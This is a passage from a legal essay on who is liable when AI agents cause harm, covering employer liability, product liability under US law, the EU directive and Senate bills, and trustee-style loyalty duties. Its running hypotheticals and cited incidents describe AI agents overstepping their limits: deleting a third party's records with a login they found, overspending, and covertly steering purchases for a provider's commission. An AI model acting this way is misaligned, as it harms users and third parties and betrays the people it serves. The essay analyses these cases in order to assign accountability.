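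*Operational Agency* helps victims prove fault without making anyone strictly liable. If no reasonable developer could have predicted the harm and the safeguards were sound, nobody is at fault and the supplier bears its own loss. Lior would make someone pay even then. According to Yao, Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, would also make such cases rarer by assessing foreseeability in general terms, since alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when a particular failure is not.

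### Who would be the employer?

When an AI agent has several possible principals, Lior would choose, case by case, whoever was best able to supervise and direct it. One example is based on a security robot that ran over a small child at a California mall. The mall is probably the principal if it chose the robot's route and could monitor it. If the designer also knew of the fault and had not updated the software, the two share the liability. Lior would make joint principals jointly and severally liable, meaning the victim can collect the full amount from any of them.

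Lior expected control to pass from designers to owners and operators as AI became common. That is plausible for a robot that a mall buys and keeps, but less so for Ada's AI agent, which the provider can change overnight for every customer.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem over temporary workers. An agency hires a typist and sends her to a client, who gives the daily instructions. If she injures someone, courts commonly look at which business controlled the relevant part of the work, and sometimes hold both liable. Ada controls what the AI agent buys, but the provider controls how the agent responds to error messages, and Event B arose from an error.

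The case for holding the provider liable is stronger still when the user is a household. Households are not exempt in principle, since respondeat superior has long applied to people who employ servants at home. But a family that asks an AI agent to book a holiday earns no revenue from the task and has no customers to whom it can pass on a loss. A $60,000 judgment could ruin it, while a provider with 100,000 customers could recover the same sum by charging each of them 60 cents. Ada's shop is a business, but its ability to absorb such a loss is closer to a household's than to a provider's.

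*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests protecting users another way, by running capable AI agents through limited-liability companies called "A-corps". The owner would normally risk only the company's assets, though courts could sometimes reach the owner's own. The paper argues that requiring A-corps may eventually be prudent. Victims would then know whom to sue, but an A-corp with $5,000 could not pay for the supplier's records. The paper leaves open stronger respondeat superior, or even unlimited liability for owners, if too many victims went unpaid.

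### The employer's own carelessness

An employer can also be liable for its own negligence in choosing, training or supervising a worker. A haulage firm, for example, is careless when it hires a driver without checking for drunk-driving convictions. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the worker's conduct must have caused the harm but need not itself have been a wrong, although some American courts require that it was.

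The Restatement's version of this claim fits AI agents without analogy, because the careless party is a person or a company. Ada might be negligent if she chose an AI agent known for deleting files, turned off its approval requests, or let it search the whole computer when one folder would have been enough. The provider might be negligent if it picked a model that had failed its own tests or ignored complaints from other customers.

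Lior thinks this form of liability is too weak on its own, because companies would have less reason to improve their practices if victims bore the remaining losses.

English law also has a rule that does not depend on employment. Under a *non-delegable duty*, an organisation remains responsible for certain tasks even if it gives them to a contractor, as a hospital may for treating its patients. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the UK Taskforce expanded its analysis of these duties in its final statement. They usually protect people who depend on the defendant, such as patients or schoolchildren, so a paper supplier would be unlikely to benefit.

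### Event B with two possible employers

Suppose Ada is the employer. She can give the AI agent tasks and stop it at any time, and the arrangement is open-ended, as with an employee. But she does not decide how it handles errors or whether it may use logins it finds. Under the control test, she looks more like a customer who has hired a contractor. She would look more like an employer if she approved every step, so the test unfortunately gives users a reason to supervise less.

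If a court treated Ada as the employer anyway, the other two requirements would be fairly easy to meet. The deletion would be a wrong if a clerk had done it, though the limits on recovering pure economic loss in negligence might still affect the supplier's claim. The deletion would also be within the scope of employment, because Ada had assigned the order and the AI agent deleted the records to get it through. Yao's test gives the same answer on scope, because the log would connect the deletion to Ada's goal, so it would not be drift. Ada would be liable even if she had forbidden the use of other people's logins.

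Now suppose the provider is the employer. It wrote the AI agent's standing instructions, decides which actions need approval and can suspend the agent for every customer at once. Carrying out customers' errands is the provider's business, so the deletion is within the scope of that work too. The developer is a less natural employer unless it also runs the AI agent, since training a model is more like schooling a worker than employing one.

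To see how much the choice matters, imagine that a jury could assign fault to the AI agent as it would to a clerk. It puts 70% on the AI agent's conduct, 20% on Ada for leaving the login in an old file, and 10% on the provider for not requiring approval. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the $60,000 would divide as follows:

| Employer | Ada pays | The provider pays |
|---|---|---|
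| Ada | $54,000 | $6,000 |
| The provider | $12,000 | $48,000 |

Even if neither Ada nor the provider had been careless, whichever of them was the employer would owe the full $60,000.

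## Is an AI agent a product, and when is it defective?

Product liability concerns a thing that a company sold, so unlike the rule on employers, it doesn't require a wrongdoer or someone who counts as the wrongdoer's employer. In Event B, the supplier would have to show that Ada's AI agent is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused a kind of loss this body of law compensates. The supplier could bring the claim without having bought the agent, because American courts extended the protection from buyers to bystanders decades ago. Florida's highest court did so in 1976, in a case where a road grader had struck a pedestrian.

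### Why courts hesitated over software

Judges developed American product liability rules for things like cars, water heaters and chairs. The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, can count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property, but services cannot. Software is intangible, and customers increasingly rent it by the month from a company that continues to run and change it, which looks a lot like a service. In 2023 a California court described Facebook as more like a service than a product, because it is a platform that connects its users.

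Courts also worried about making companies pay for ideas. One mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. In 2002, a federal court in Connecticut held that the game was not a product for the purposes of her claim, because the alleged harm came from what the game expressed. Another court refused to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons. On this reasoning, a book is a defective product if its binding is poisonous but not if its advice is bad.

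The same distinction allowed later claimants to bring product liability claims. In a 2022 Florida case, a person hit by a Lyft driver said that the Lyft app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked.

### What *Garcia* decided

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with AI characters on the app Character.AI. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. It also argued that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

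On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in central Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself, and not from ideas or expressions within it. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned what the characters said about sex and suicide. Others concerned the design of the app, which did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had its characters imitate human mannerisms. She reasoned that although the conversations may have done the harm, the design had made them possible. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

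The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. According to the complaint, Google had contributed technology and helped to integrate its models into the app, and the integrated model had made the app defective. This matters to developers because their models are components of other companies' AI agents. A component maker is generally liable if the component is itself defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product and the integration caused the defect. A developer that only sells access to its model is hard to hold liable on the second ground. The supplier would have a much better case if the developer's engineers had helped Ada's provider decide how the AI agent should respond to errors.

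*Garcia* is encouraging for claimants but a weak precedent. It was one trial judge's reading of Florida law, on facts the judge had to assume were true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this and several related suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed the product ruling. When the ruling came out, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins of this kind might give claimants false hope.

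OpenAI faces three suits in a Florida federal court over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that ChatGPT cannot be a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

The argument about information would not help the provider in Event B. The deletion command that Ada's AI agent sent was text of a sort, but the supplier lost its records because a computer carried out the command, without anyone having to read it or be persuaded by it. AI agents are therefore easier to classify as products than chatbots, at least where the objection is about ideas and expression.

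The objection about services is harder to answer, because an AI agent performs tasks for its user. Ada and the supplier may want opposite answers. Ada's best argument over the secret commission in Event C is that the provider undertook to buy on her behalf, which describes a service. But a court need not choose one label for every purpose. Under the approach in *Garcia*, it could treat the provider's software as a product when a design flaw injures a stranger, and still ask separately what the provider had promised its customer.

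### Three kinds of defect

A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable even if its quality control was excellent. A *design defect* is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit has it. Under the Restatement (Third), the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that not using it made the product not reasonably safe. A *warning defect* is the lack of a reasonable instruction or warning about a foreseeable risk.

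Manufacturing defects should be rare in AI agents because every copy of a model is the same. Few errors would qualify beyond a provider installing a corrupted file or the wrong version. A bolder claimant could argue that a developer's published rules for its model are the intended design, so every breach of them is a manufacturing defect. PocketOS could then have used Cursor's list of the rules it had broken as strong evidence of a defect, without having to propose a better design. Courts will probably resist this argument because the tendency to break the rules is present in every copy, which is characteristic of a design defect, and because accepting it would favor companies that published no rules.

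Warnings to users do little for third parties. If the provider warned Ada that its AI agent may delete files, the supplier would never see the warning. Even users have trouble with claims of inadequate warning, because a user who ignored the existing warning can hardly show that a better one would have prevented the harm.

That leaves design, and states differ over how to judge it. Some ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, a test that is hard to apply when consumers have no settled expectations of AI agents. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a further debate over whether to define a defect in AI by its average performance, its inherent risk or the degree of user control. The choice matters because an AI agent that made fewer mistakes than human clerks would pass a test of average performance, even if its provider could have removed the remaining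 mistakes for almost nothing.

### What an approval step costs

The other common test for design defects is the *risk-utility test*, which compares the harm an alternative design would have prevented with the alternative's cost and any loss of usefulness.

Suppose again that one order in 20,000 ends in a deletion like the one in Event B, and that the provider's 100,000 customers each place 20 orders a year. Together they place two million orders a year, and 100 of those end in deletions. At $60,000 each, the deletions cause $6 million of harm a year.

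The supplier's expert proposes that the AI agent ask the user before deleting anything it did not create. On average, each customer gets such a request once a month and takes 20 seconds to answer it. If the customer's time is worth $36 an hour, or one cent a second, the step costs each customer $2.40 a year and all of them together $240,000. Even if it stops only 80% of the deletions, because some people will click "approve" without reading, it prevents $4.8 million of harm, twenty times its cost. Unless the provider could point to another drawback, a court would very likely find the design without this step defective.

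The expert could instead have proposed that customers approve every action. If an order takes 60 actions and each approval takes five seconds, this step would cost each customer $60 a year in time, or $6 million across all customers. That equals the harm from all the deletions, so the step would not be worthwhile even if it prevented every deletion. It would not prevent them all, because people soon stop reading approval requests when they receive 1,200 a year.

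The supplier therefore has to propose the right alternative design and provide evidence that it would have worked. Hiring someone to test an AI agent's design could use up much of a $60,000 claim. Strict liability for design is also less strict than it sounds, because the calculation is close to Learned Hand's formula for negligence. The difference is that the court judges the product and does not have to establish which employee was careless.

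### The EU's answer

The EU has settled many of these questions by legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, counts software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, specify that this covers AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

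A company that puts its own name on somebody else's AI agent counts as the manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses for businesses that resell agents. The developer can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component, unless it proves that the defect came from that company's design or instructions. A victim can claim the whole amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against an importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

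#### Defects that appear after the sale

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not formally have to propose a better design. A court must consider foreseeable use, including misuse caused by a lapse of concentration, which probably covers Ada's forgotten login. It must also consider how the product is likely to interact with other products, and any ability to keep learning. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

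The manufacturer of an ordinary product can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence largely disappears for software, because the manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. During that time, it is liable for defects that come from the software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. So if a provider's March update makes its AI agent more willing to use logins it finds, the provider cannot escape liability by arguing that the January version was safe. It also cannot leave a known weakness unrepaired. A manufacturer may escape liability if the owner refuses to install an update, but Ada's AI agent runs on the provider's servers, so she has no updates to install.

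The manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. A provider could hardly use this defence for Event B, because the PocketOS deletion was in the news in April 2026. A member state may also restrict the defence, within limits.

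#### Evidence and presumptions

Suppose that the AI agent had deleted a family's photographs. The family would have to prove its loss, the defect and the link between them, all from outside a system that it did not build. The directive eases this in several ways:

- Once the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The court can also require the provider to present it in a form that people can understand.
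- If the provider does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If a defect typically causes this kind of damage, the court presumes that it did so here.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

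The provider can rebut each of these presumptions. Still, they deal fairly well with the opacity that UIC Law Library lists among the main obstacles to treating AI as a product. Under the recitals, for example, claimants do not have to explain an AI system's particular characteristics to show that proof would be too difficult. The recitals also compare an obvious malfunction to a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An AI agent that deletes a stranger's files while buying paper seems to be a good candidate for an obvious malfunction.

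#### From 9 December 2026

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release that week announced that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). German consumers will be able to claim for lost data as well as for faulty apps, according to Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

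Austria is late in transposing the directive. It consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had put no bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In the meantime, an Austrian victim cannot sue a company directly under the directive, because directives bind states, not private parties. However, Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

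The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December, and the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. An AI agent on sale since the summer could still come under the new rules later, because under the recitals a product counts as newly supplied on the date an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it. A bug fix would not be a substantial modification, but replacing the underlying model might be, if it increased the danger and changed what the agent could do in a way the original risk assessment had not foreseen.

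### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in the US Senate would also settle whether AI is a product. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* on 29 September 2025. They argue that AI companies often put speed ahead of safety, and that liability would correct this without prescribing how companies build their systems.

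The bill would let individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue a developer in federal court. They could claim for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty (a specific promise about the product), or an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a design claim would require proof that a reasonable alternative was feasible. The calculations about approval steps would therefore still matter. Claimants could use circumstantial evidence if the harm was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect.

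Under the bill's broad definitions, a "developer" is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, which would cover both the developer and the provider of Ada's AI agent. A "deployer" is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others, which includes Ada.

Deployers would normally be liable only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and forgetting an old login is neither. But under the rule described in Durbin and Hawley's section-by-section summary, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the claimant can hold a deployer liable to the same extent as the developer. On a literal reading, Ada could have to pay for a defect in software she rents because its developer had gone bankrupt. She could ask the developer to reimburse her, but an insolvent company is unlikely to do so. The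 rule makes more sense for a business that supplies an AI agent to others than for a print shop that only uses one.

The National Law Review expects it to be hard to prove causation and to identify a defect at the time of sale, since a learning system may change afterwards. It also questions whether it is fair to apply the Act to harm that predates its passage. Opponents add that the bill could discourage start-ups.

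The AI LEAD Act was at an early stage in October 2025, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Senators from both parties have since called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, citing cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### Money lost on unwanted paper

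Ada's loss in Event A is the $16,000 spent beyond what she intended. Nobody was hurt and nothing broke. American courts generally do not allow a product liability claim for pure economic loss. They apply this *economic-loss rule* most firmly to a buyer whose purchase worked badly, because the buyer and seller could have dealt with that risk in their contract. Ada must therefore rely on her subscription terms and on whatever the provider promised about spending limits.

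The EU directive does not help Ada either, because it does not impose liability for pure economic loss alone. ActuIA contrasts the directive with a warning from JPMorgan Chase on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. Those customers could be private individuals, but the directive would not cover their lost money either.

The AI LEAD Act might help if the provider had advertised that its AI agent never exceeds a budget, because that claim could be an express warranty. The bill covers harm to a "business or consumer", but its sponsors' summary does not define harm, so it is unclear whether overspending would count.

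### Are the supplier's $60,000 covered?

In the United States, the supplier's product liability claim would probably fail. The supplier would have to persuade a court that the AI agent is a product and that its design was defective. The defect looks easier to prove, because a narrow approval step would cost little to add. Even then, the economic-loss rule would bar the claim unless the court treated the deleted records as damaged property.

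Suppose $15,000 of the loss is the cost of rebuilding the records and $45,000 is sales lost in the meantime. If the records are property, the supplier can usually claim both sums, because lost profits that follow from property damage are not *pure* economic loss. If they aren't property, it will probably get neither. In insurance disputes, courts have disagreed about whether losing data counts as property damage. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona held that a power cut had physically damaged computers by wiping their programming, but in 2003 a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property.

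Ada's part in the loss is less of an obstacle. American manufacturers must generally allow for foreseeable misuse, and people do leave passwords unsecured. The provider would have a stronger defense if Ada had switched off its approval step or connected software that bypassed it, since a manufacturer can usually avoid liability for a substantial alteration it could not foresee. In the EU, a third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, though the victim's own fault can.

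Under the EU directive, the $60,000 is clearly not covered. Only natural persons can claim, and the supplier is a company. Even a sole trader would fail, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. The exclusions are stricter for data than for physical property:

| What the AI agent damages | Covered by the EU directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company's order records | No | Companies cannot claim |
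| A freelancer's client files | No | The files are professional data |
| A freelancer's address book, used for clients and friends | No | Any professional use excludes data |
| A laptop that a freelancer uses for work and at home | Yes | Only exclusively professional property is excluded |
| A family's photographs | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost | They are private data |

The directive leaves other claims under national law intact, so the supplier could still try to prove that the provider was at fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have helped claimants, including businesses, get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify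 EU law.

Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn proposal back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, talks to Jahangir about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in an October 2026 debate, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody would excuse a phone charger that exploded at home by calling it innovative. But an exploding charger injures people and damages their homes, and the new product directive already covers much of that harm. The supplier's claim is a better argument for reviving the proposal, because the victim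 is a business that has lost only data and sales.

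## Can trust law keep an AI agent loyal to its user?

Trust law is stricter about loyalty than almost any other body of law, so it is a natural candidate for Event C, in which Ada's AI agent favours a seller that pays the provider a commission. Product liability is little use to her because the AI agent worked as the provider intended and her only loss was $300.

In a trust, a *trustee* holds property for the benefit of someone else, the *beneficiary*. A grandmother might give her brother $200,000 to hold in trust for a grandchild's education. The brother becomes the legal owner, so banks and brokers deal with him alone, but he may use the money only for the grandchild.

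The duty of loyalty requires the trustee to act solely in the grandchild's interest. If he buys the trust's shares for himself, American courts traditionally apply a "no further inquiry" rule, which lets the grandchild undo the sale even if the trustee paid a fair price. The duty of prudence requires him to manage the money with reasonable care and skill. He must also keep records and account for his actions, and courts tend to resolve doubts against a trustee whose records are poor. A beneficiary can demand an account without evidence of wrongdoing, which an ordinary customer like Ada cannot do.

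### Title and control

Like a trustee, a legal agent owes loyalty, but the agent normally has to follow the principal's instructions and deals with property the principal still owns. A trustee owns the trust property and follows the terms of the trust, and the beneficiary usually has no right to give orders.

This affects who owes money to outsiders. If a trustee had ordered the $18,000 of paper in Event A, the seller could not normally have claimed the price from the beneficiary. But a trustee who takes instructions from the beneficiary is also a legal agent, so the beneficiary loses this protection.

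| | Human buyer | Trustee | Ada's provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the money? | The principal | The trustee, for the beneficiary | Ada |
| Who decides how to use it? | The principal, who can give new instructions at any time | The trustee, within the terms of the trust | Ada sets the task, and the provider controls how the AI agent does it |
| Who owes the price of a purchase? | The principal | The trustee, usually out of the trust property | Probably Ada |

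The provider is not strictly a trustee, because it has access to Ada's money without owning it. Ada still faces a similar risk. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on conversational AI, explains fiduciary duties as protection for people who depend on someone with expertise they lack. Ada cannot see the provider's instructions to the AI agent, and probably could not assess them if she could.

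### A company with nobody in it

An AI agent cannot be a trustee because it cannot own property. A will that named one would not necessarily fail, because courts appoint a person or company to serve when a trust lacks a trustee.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has proposed a way around this, most fully in the book *Autonomous Organizations* (2021). Someone forms a limited liability company (LLC) with a founding agreement that says the company will do whatever a particular program decides. The founder transfers money to the company and then resigns, leaving it with no members. The software is still not a legal person, but it controls a company that is. LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that under some of them the founding agreement can override this rule.

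Matthew Scherer objected that courts should not read the statutes this way, because legislators did not write them to create companies without people. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought the scheme might well work and considered this a danger. A company run by software has no one to imprison, so it would suit criminals, and if one state or country tried to shut it down, it could move its business to another.

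Such a company may also be unable to serve as Ada's trustee, because states generally license companies that offer trust services to the public, and a regulator is unlikely to license one with no staff. Like an A-corp, the company might also have too little money to compensate Ada. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, cites Bayern's book beside the example of a founder who has AI agents do a start-up's market research, prototype and investor pitch without supervision. Kolt notes that it may be hard to hold that founder vicariously liable. In Bayern's version the founder has left, so a victim would be worse off.

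### A trustee who uses an AI agent

A human trustee can use an AI agent without any of this. Suppose the print shop belongs to a trust for Ada's benefit, and the trustee, Tom, uses the AI agent to buy the shop's paper.

Trustees once had to do personally whatever they could reasonably be expected to do. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted, now lets a trustee delegate whatever a prudent trustee with similar skills would delegate. The trustee must take reasonable care in choosing the delegate, setting the scope and terms of the job, and reviewing the work from time to time. A trustee who does this is not liable to the beneficiary for what the delegate does. The delegate owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to comply with the terms.

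This exchange fails with an AI agent, because Tom would escape liability and the software could not take on the duty meant to replace his. English law avoids the problem because the Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees authorise "any person" as their agent, and software is not a person. American courts could reach the same result by asking whether the provider had accepted the delegated job. If it had, Ada could claim against the provider. If it had only supplied software, Tom would have bought the paper himself with a tool, and he would have to show that using it this way was prudent.

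The delegation rules are still a good guide to what prudence requires. Before relying on the AI agent, Tom should find out how often it makes mistakes with orders. He should put the $2,000 limit on the payment account. A quarterly review may be enough for a fund manager, but an AI agent could place dozens of orders within minutes, so Tom needs an alert for each one. He should also make some decisions himself. The English statute does not let the trustees of a family trust delegate decisions about how to distribute its property, so Tom could let someone else buy the paper but would have to decide himself how much of the shop's profit Ada receives.

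### Information fiduciaries

Ada has no trustee, so the useful question in her case is whether the provider should owe her the kind of loyalty a trustee would, even though it doesn't hold her property. A similar debate about social networks and search engines began more than ten years ago.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2014 that the law treat online companies as "information fiduciaries". Balkin (2015) developed the theory more fully as a way to protect privacy and stop online companies from overreaching. He modeled it on the duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty that doctors and lawyers owe. Part of the theory's appeal was constitutional. American companies can challenge privacy laws as restrictions on speech, but few people think a lawyer has a right to publish a client's secrets. Balkin argued that companies that invite people's trust in order to collect their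 data are in a similar position.

*Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes Balkin's definition, which ties these special duties to the information a company obtains through the relationship. That is slightly too narrow for Event C, since the provider can steer Ada to a more expensive seller knowing only that she wants paper. But the idea extends easily to this kind of steering. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a map service that routes a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant has paid for it.

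Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, made the best-known case against the proposal. Many large technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If such a company earns money by collecting users' data and selling advertisers access to their attention, what is good for shareholders is often bad for users, and the company cannot be loyal to both. Khan and Pozen compared Facebook to a doctor who earns a living by helping other people sell things to patients. They also feared that the proposal would encourage "an enervating complacency" about the power of large platforms and distract from stronger regulation.

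Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must pursue profit within the law. A company has to pay the minimum wage even if paying less would make its shareholders richer, and a statutory duty to users would bind it in the same way. The proposal was meant to change how these companies make money. Balkin also saw no need to choose between fiduciary duties and competition law. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) likewise defends the model against the corporate law objection.

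Balkin has the better legal argument. Banks and asset managers have shareholders and still owe fiduciary duties to some of their clients. The objection about incentives is harder to dismiss, because a company that loses money by being loyal will interpret its duty as narrowly as it can. But this objection applies less to Ada's provider than to Facebook, because she pays for a subscription and the provider could give up commissions and still have a business.

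When Harold Feld wrote *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* for the LPE Project, no court had recognised an information fiduciary at common law, and he thought the concept more useful as a model for legislation. Genasci Smith, Wu and King reach a similar conclusion about AI agents in *Designing Loyalty* (2026). They doubt that common law would make developers and providers owe users loyalty, because agency law requires the user to have control. They want Congress to create the duty instead. It would apply only where an AI agent acts with delegated authority, and would start with fields such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already have fiduciary duties. Starting there is politically sensible, but it would at first leave out users in other fields, such as a print shop using an agent to buy paper.

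### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Under a bill in the US Senate, Ada would not have to wait for the rules to reach her industry. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 5051, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), on 21 July 2026 as its only sponsor. It followed a discussion draft dated 29 June, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026).

The draft bill begins by requiring online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to let users appoint a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with the platform within set limits and can dismiss at any time. Amazon, for example, would have to admit such AI agents through a dedicated interface if their providers had registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address AI agents that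 operate the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does.

In exchange for access, the draft imposes duties much like a trustee's. A custodial user agent must:

- not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
- use the user's data only for the delegated task, and never for advertising, profiling or sale;
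- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records and show them to the user on request;
- not pass its authority to another company's AI system without the user's specific permission.

No contract or terms of service can waive these duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill as introduced keeps such duties, which could push providers from advertising towards subscriptions and flat fees.

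The draft's wording is weak because it places the duties on the software. It forbids conduct that will "benefit the custodial user agent", but a commission benefits the provider, which the draft defines separately. The FTC could probably rely on the user's reasonable expectations instead. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its AI agents comply, but their violations count as its own only if there is a "pattern or practice". A hidden instruction that affects every customer fits that description, while a single order for too much paper probably does not.

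The FTC would be responsible for enforcement. It could remove a provider from the register and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. The draft lets users complain but does not expressly let them sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues would not rely on private lawsuits alone, because users can't see this kind of disloyalty and usually lose too little to justify a case. The FTC can ask courts for refunds when companies break its rules, so Ada might get her $300 back, but only if the FTC decided to act.

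Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, has doubts about enforcing loyalty. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) upheld the President's power to dismiss commissioners, which makes the FTC less independent. Goodman also expects loyalty to be hard to check, because AI agents do not yet reliably explain what they did, and an honest mistake about a customer's tastes can look like favouritism. This second problem is less serious in Event C, because the provider wrote the instruction and received the commission. Its files and bank statements contain the evidence, so nobody has to explain how the model reached its output.

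The bill was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine reviewed it. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. Even if it became law, whether it protected Ada would depend on where she shopped. Under the draft's definitions, it would protect her when her AI agent bought paper on Amazon, but not when the agent emailed an order to a small paper merchant.

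### What Ada could recover for the commission

Suppose the seller in Event C paid the provider $120. Without a new statute, Ada would first have to persuade a court that the provider owed her loyalty, most likely by showing that it had undertaken to buy on her behalf. The provider might answer that she had agreed to the commission. Fiduciaries can take payments from the other side if the client consents, but the consent has to be informed. A line in the terms saying the provider "may receive compensation from partners" would not tell Ada that the money affected which seller she got.

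Someone who makes a disloyal profit must usually surrender it. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), Cedar helped a group of investors buy a Monte Carlo hotel for €211.5 million and took €10 million from the seller without properly disclosing it to them. The UK Supreme Court ruled that Cedar had held the €10 million on trust for the investors from the moment it received it, even though Cedar was their legal agent and not their trustee. Such a ruling would matter to Ada mainly if the provider went bankrupt, because her $120 would not be available to its other creditors.

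Under the Uniform Trust Code, a disloyal trustee owes the beneficiary's loss or the trustee's profit, whichever is greater. If a court applied that rule to the provider by analogy, Ada would receive $300 for her loss. If the favoured seller had turned out to be the cheapest, she would have lost nothing but could still claim the provider's $120 commission. Without that claim, the provider could take commissions from every seller and pay only when a customer could prove a loss, so there is a reason to allow what may look like a windfall.

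Neither measure of damages works if hardly anyone claims. With 100,000 customers like Ada, the provider collects $12 million in commissions. If 1% of them find out and recover $300 each, it pays $300,000 and keeps the rest. A trustee's duty to account would therefore help these customers more than the choice between the two measures. If the provider had to list the commission next to each order, many customers would find out, and a group of them or a regulator could claim the whole $12 million.

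### The supplier's records

A duty of loyalty to Ada does not help the supplier in Event B, because it is owed only to her. Even a real trust would help little. Under the Uniform Trust Code, an outsider can collect from a trustee personally only if the trustee was at fault, and otherwise can collect only from the trust property. If Ada had put her $2,000 paper budget in trust, the supplier could recover at most $2,000 of its $60,000 from the trust.

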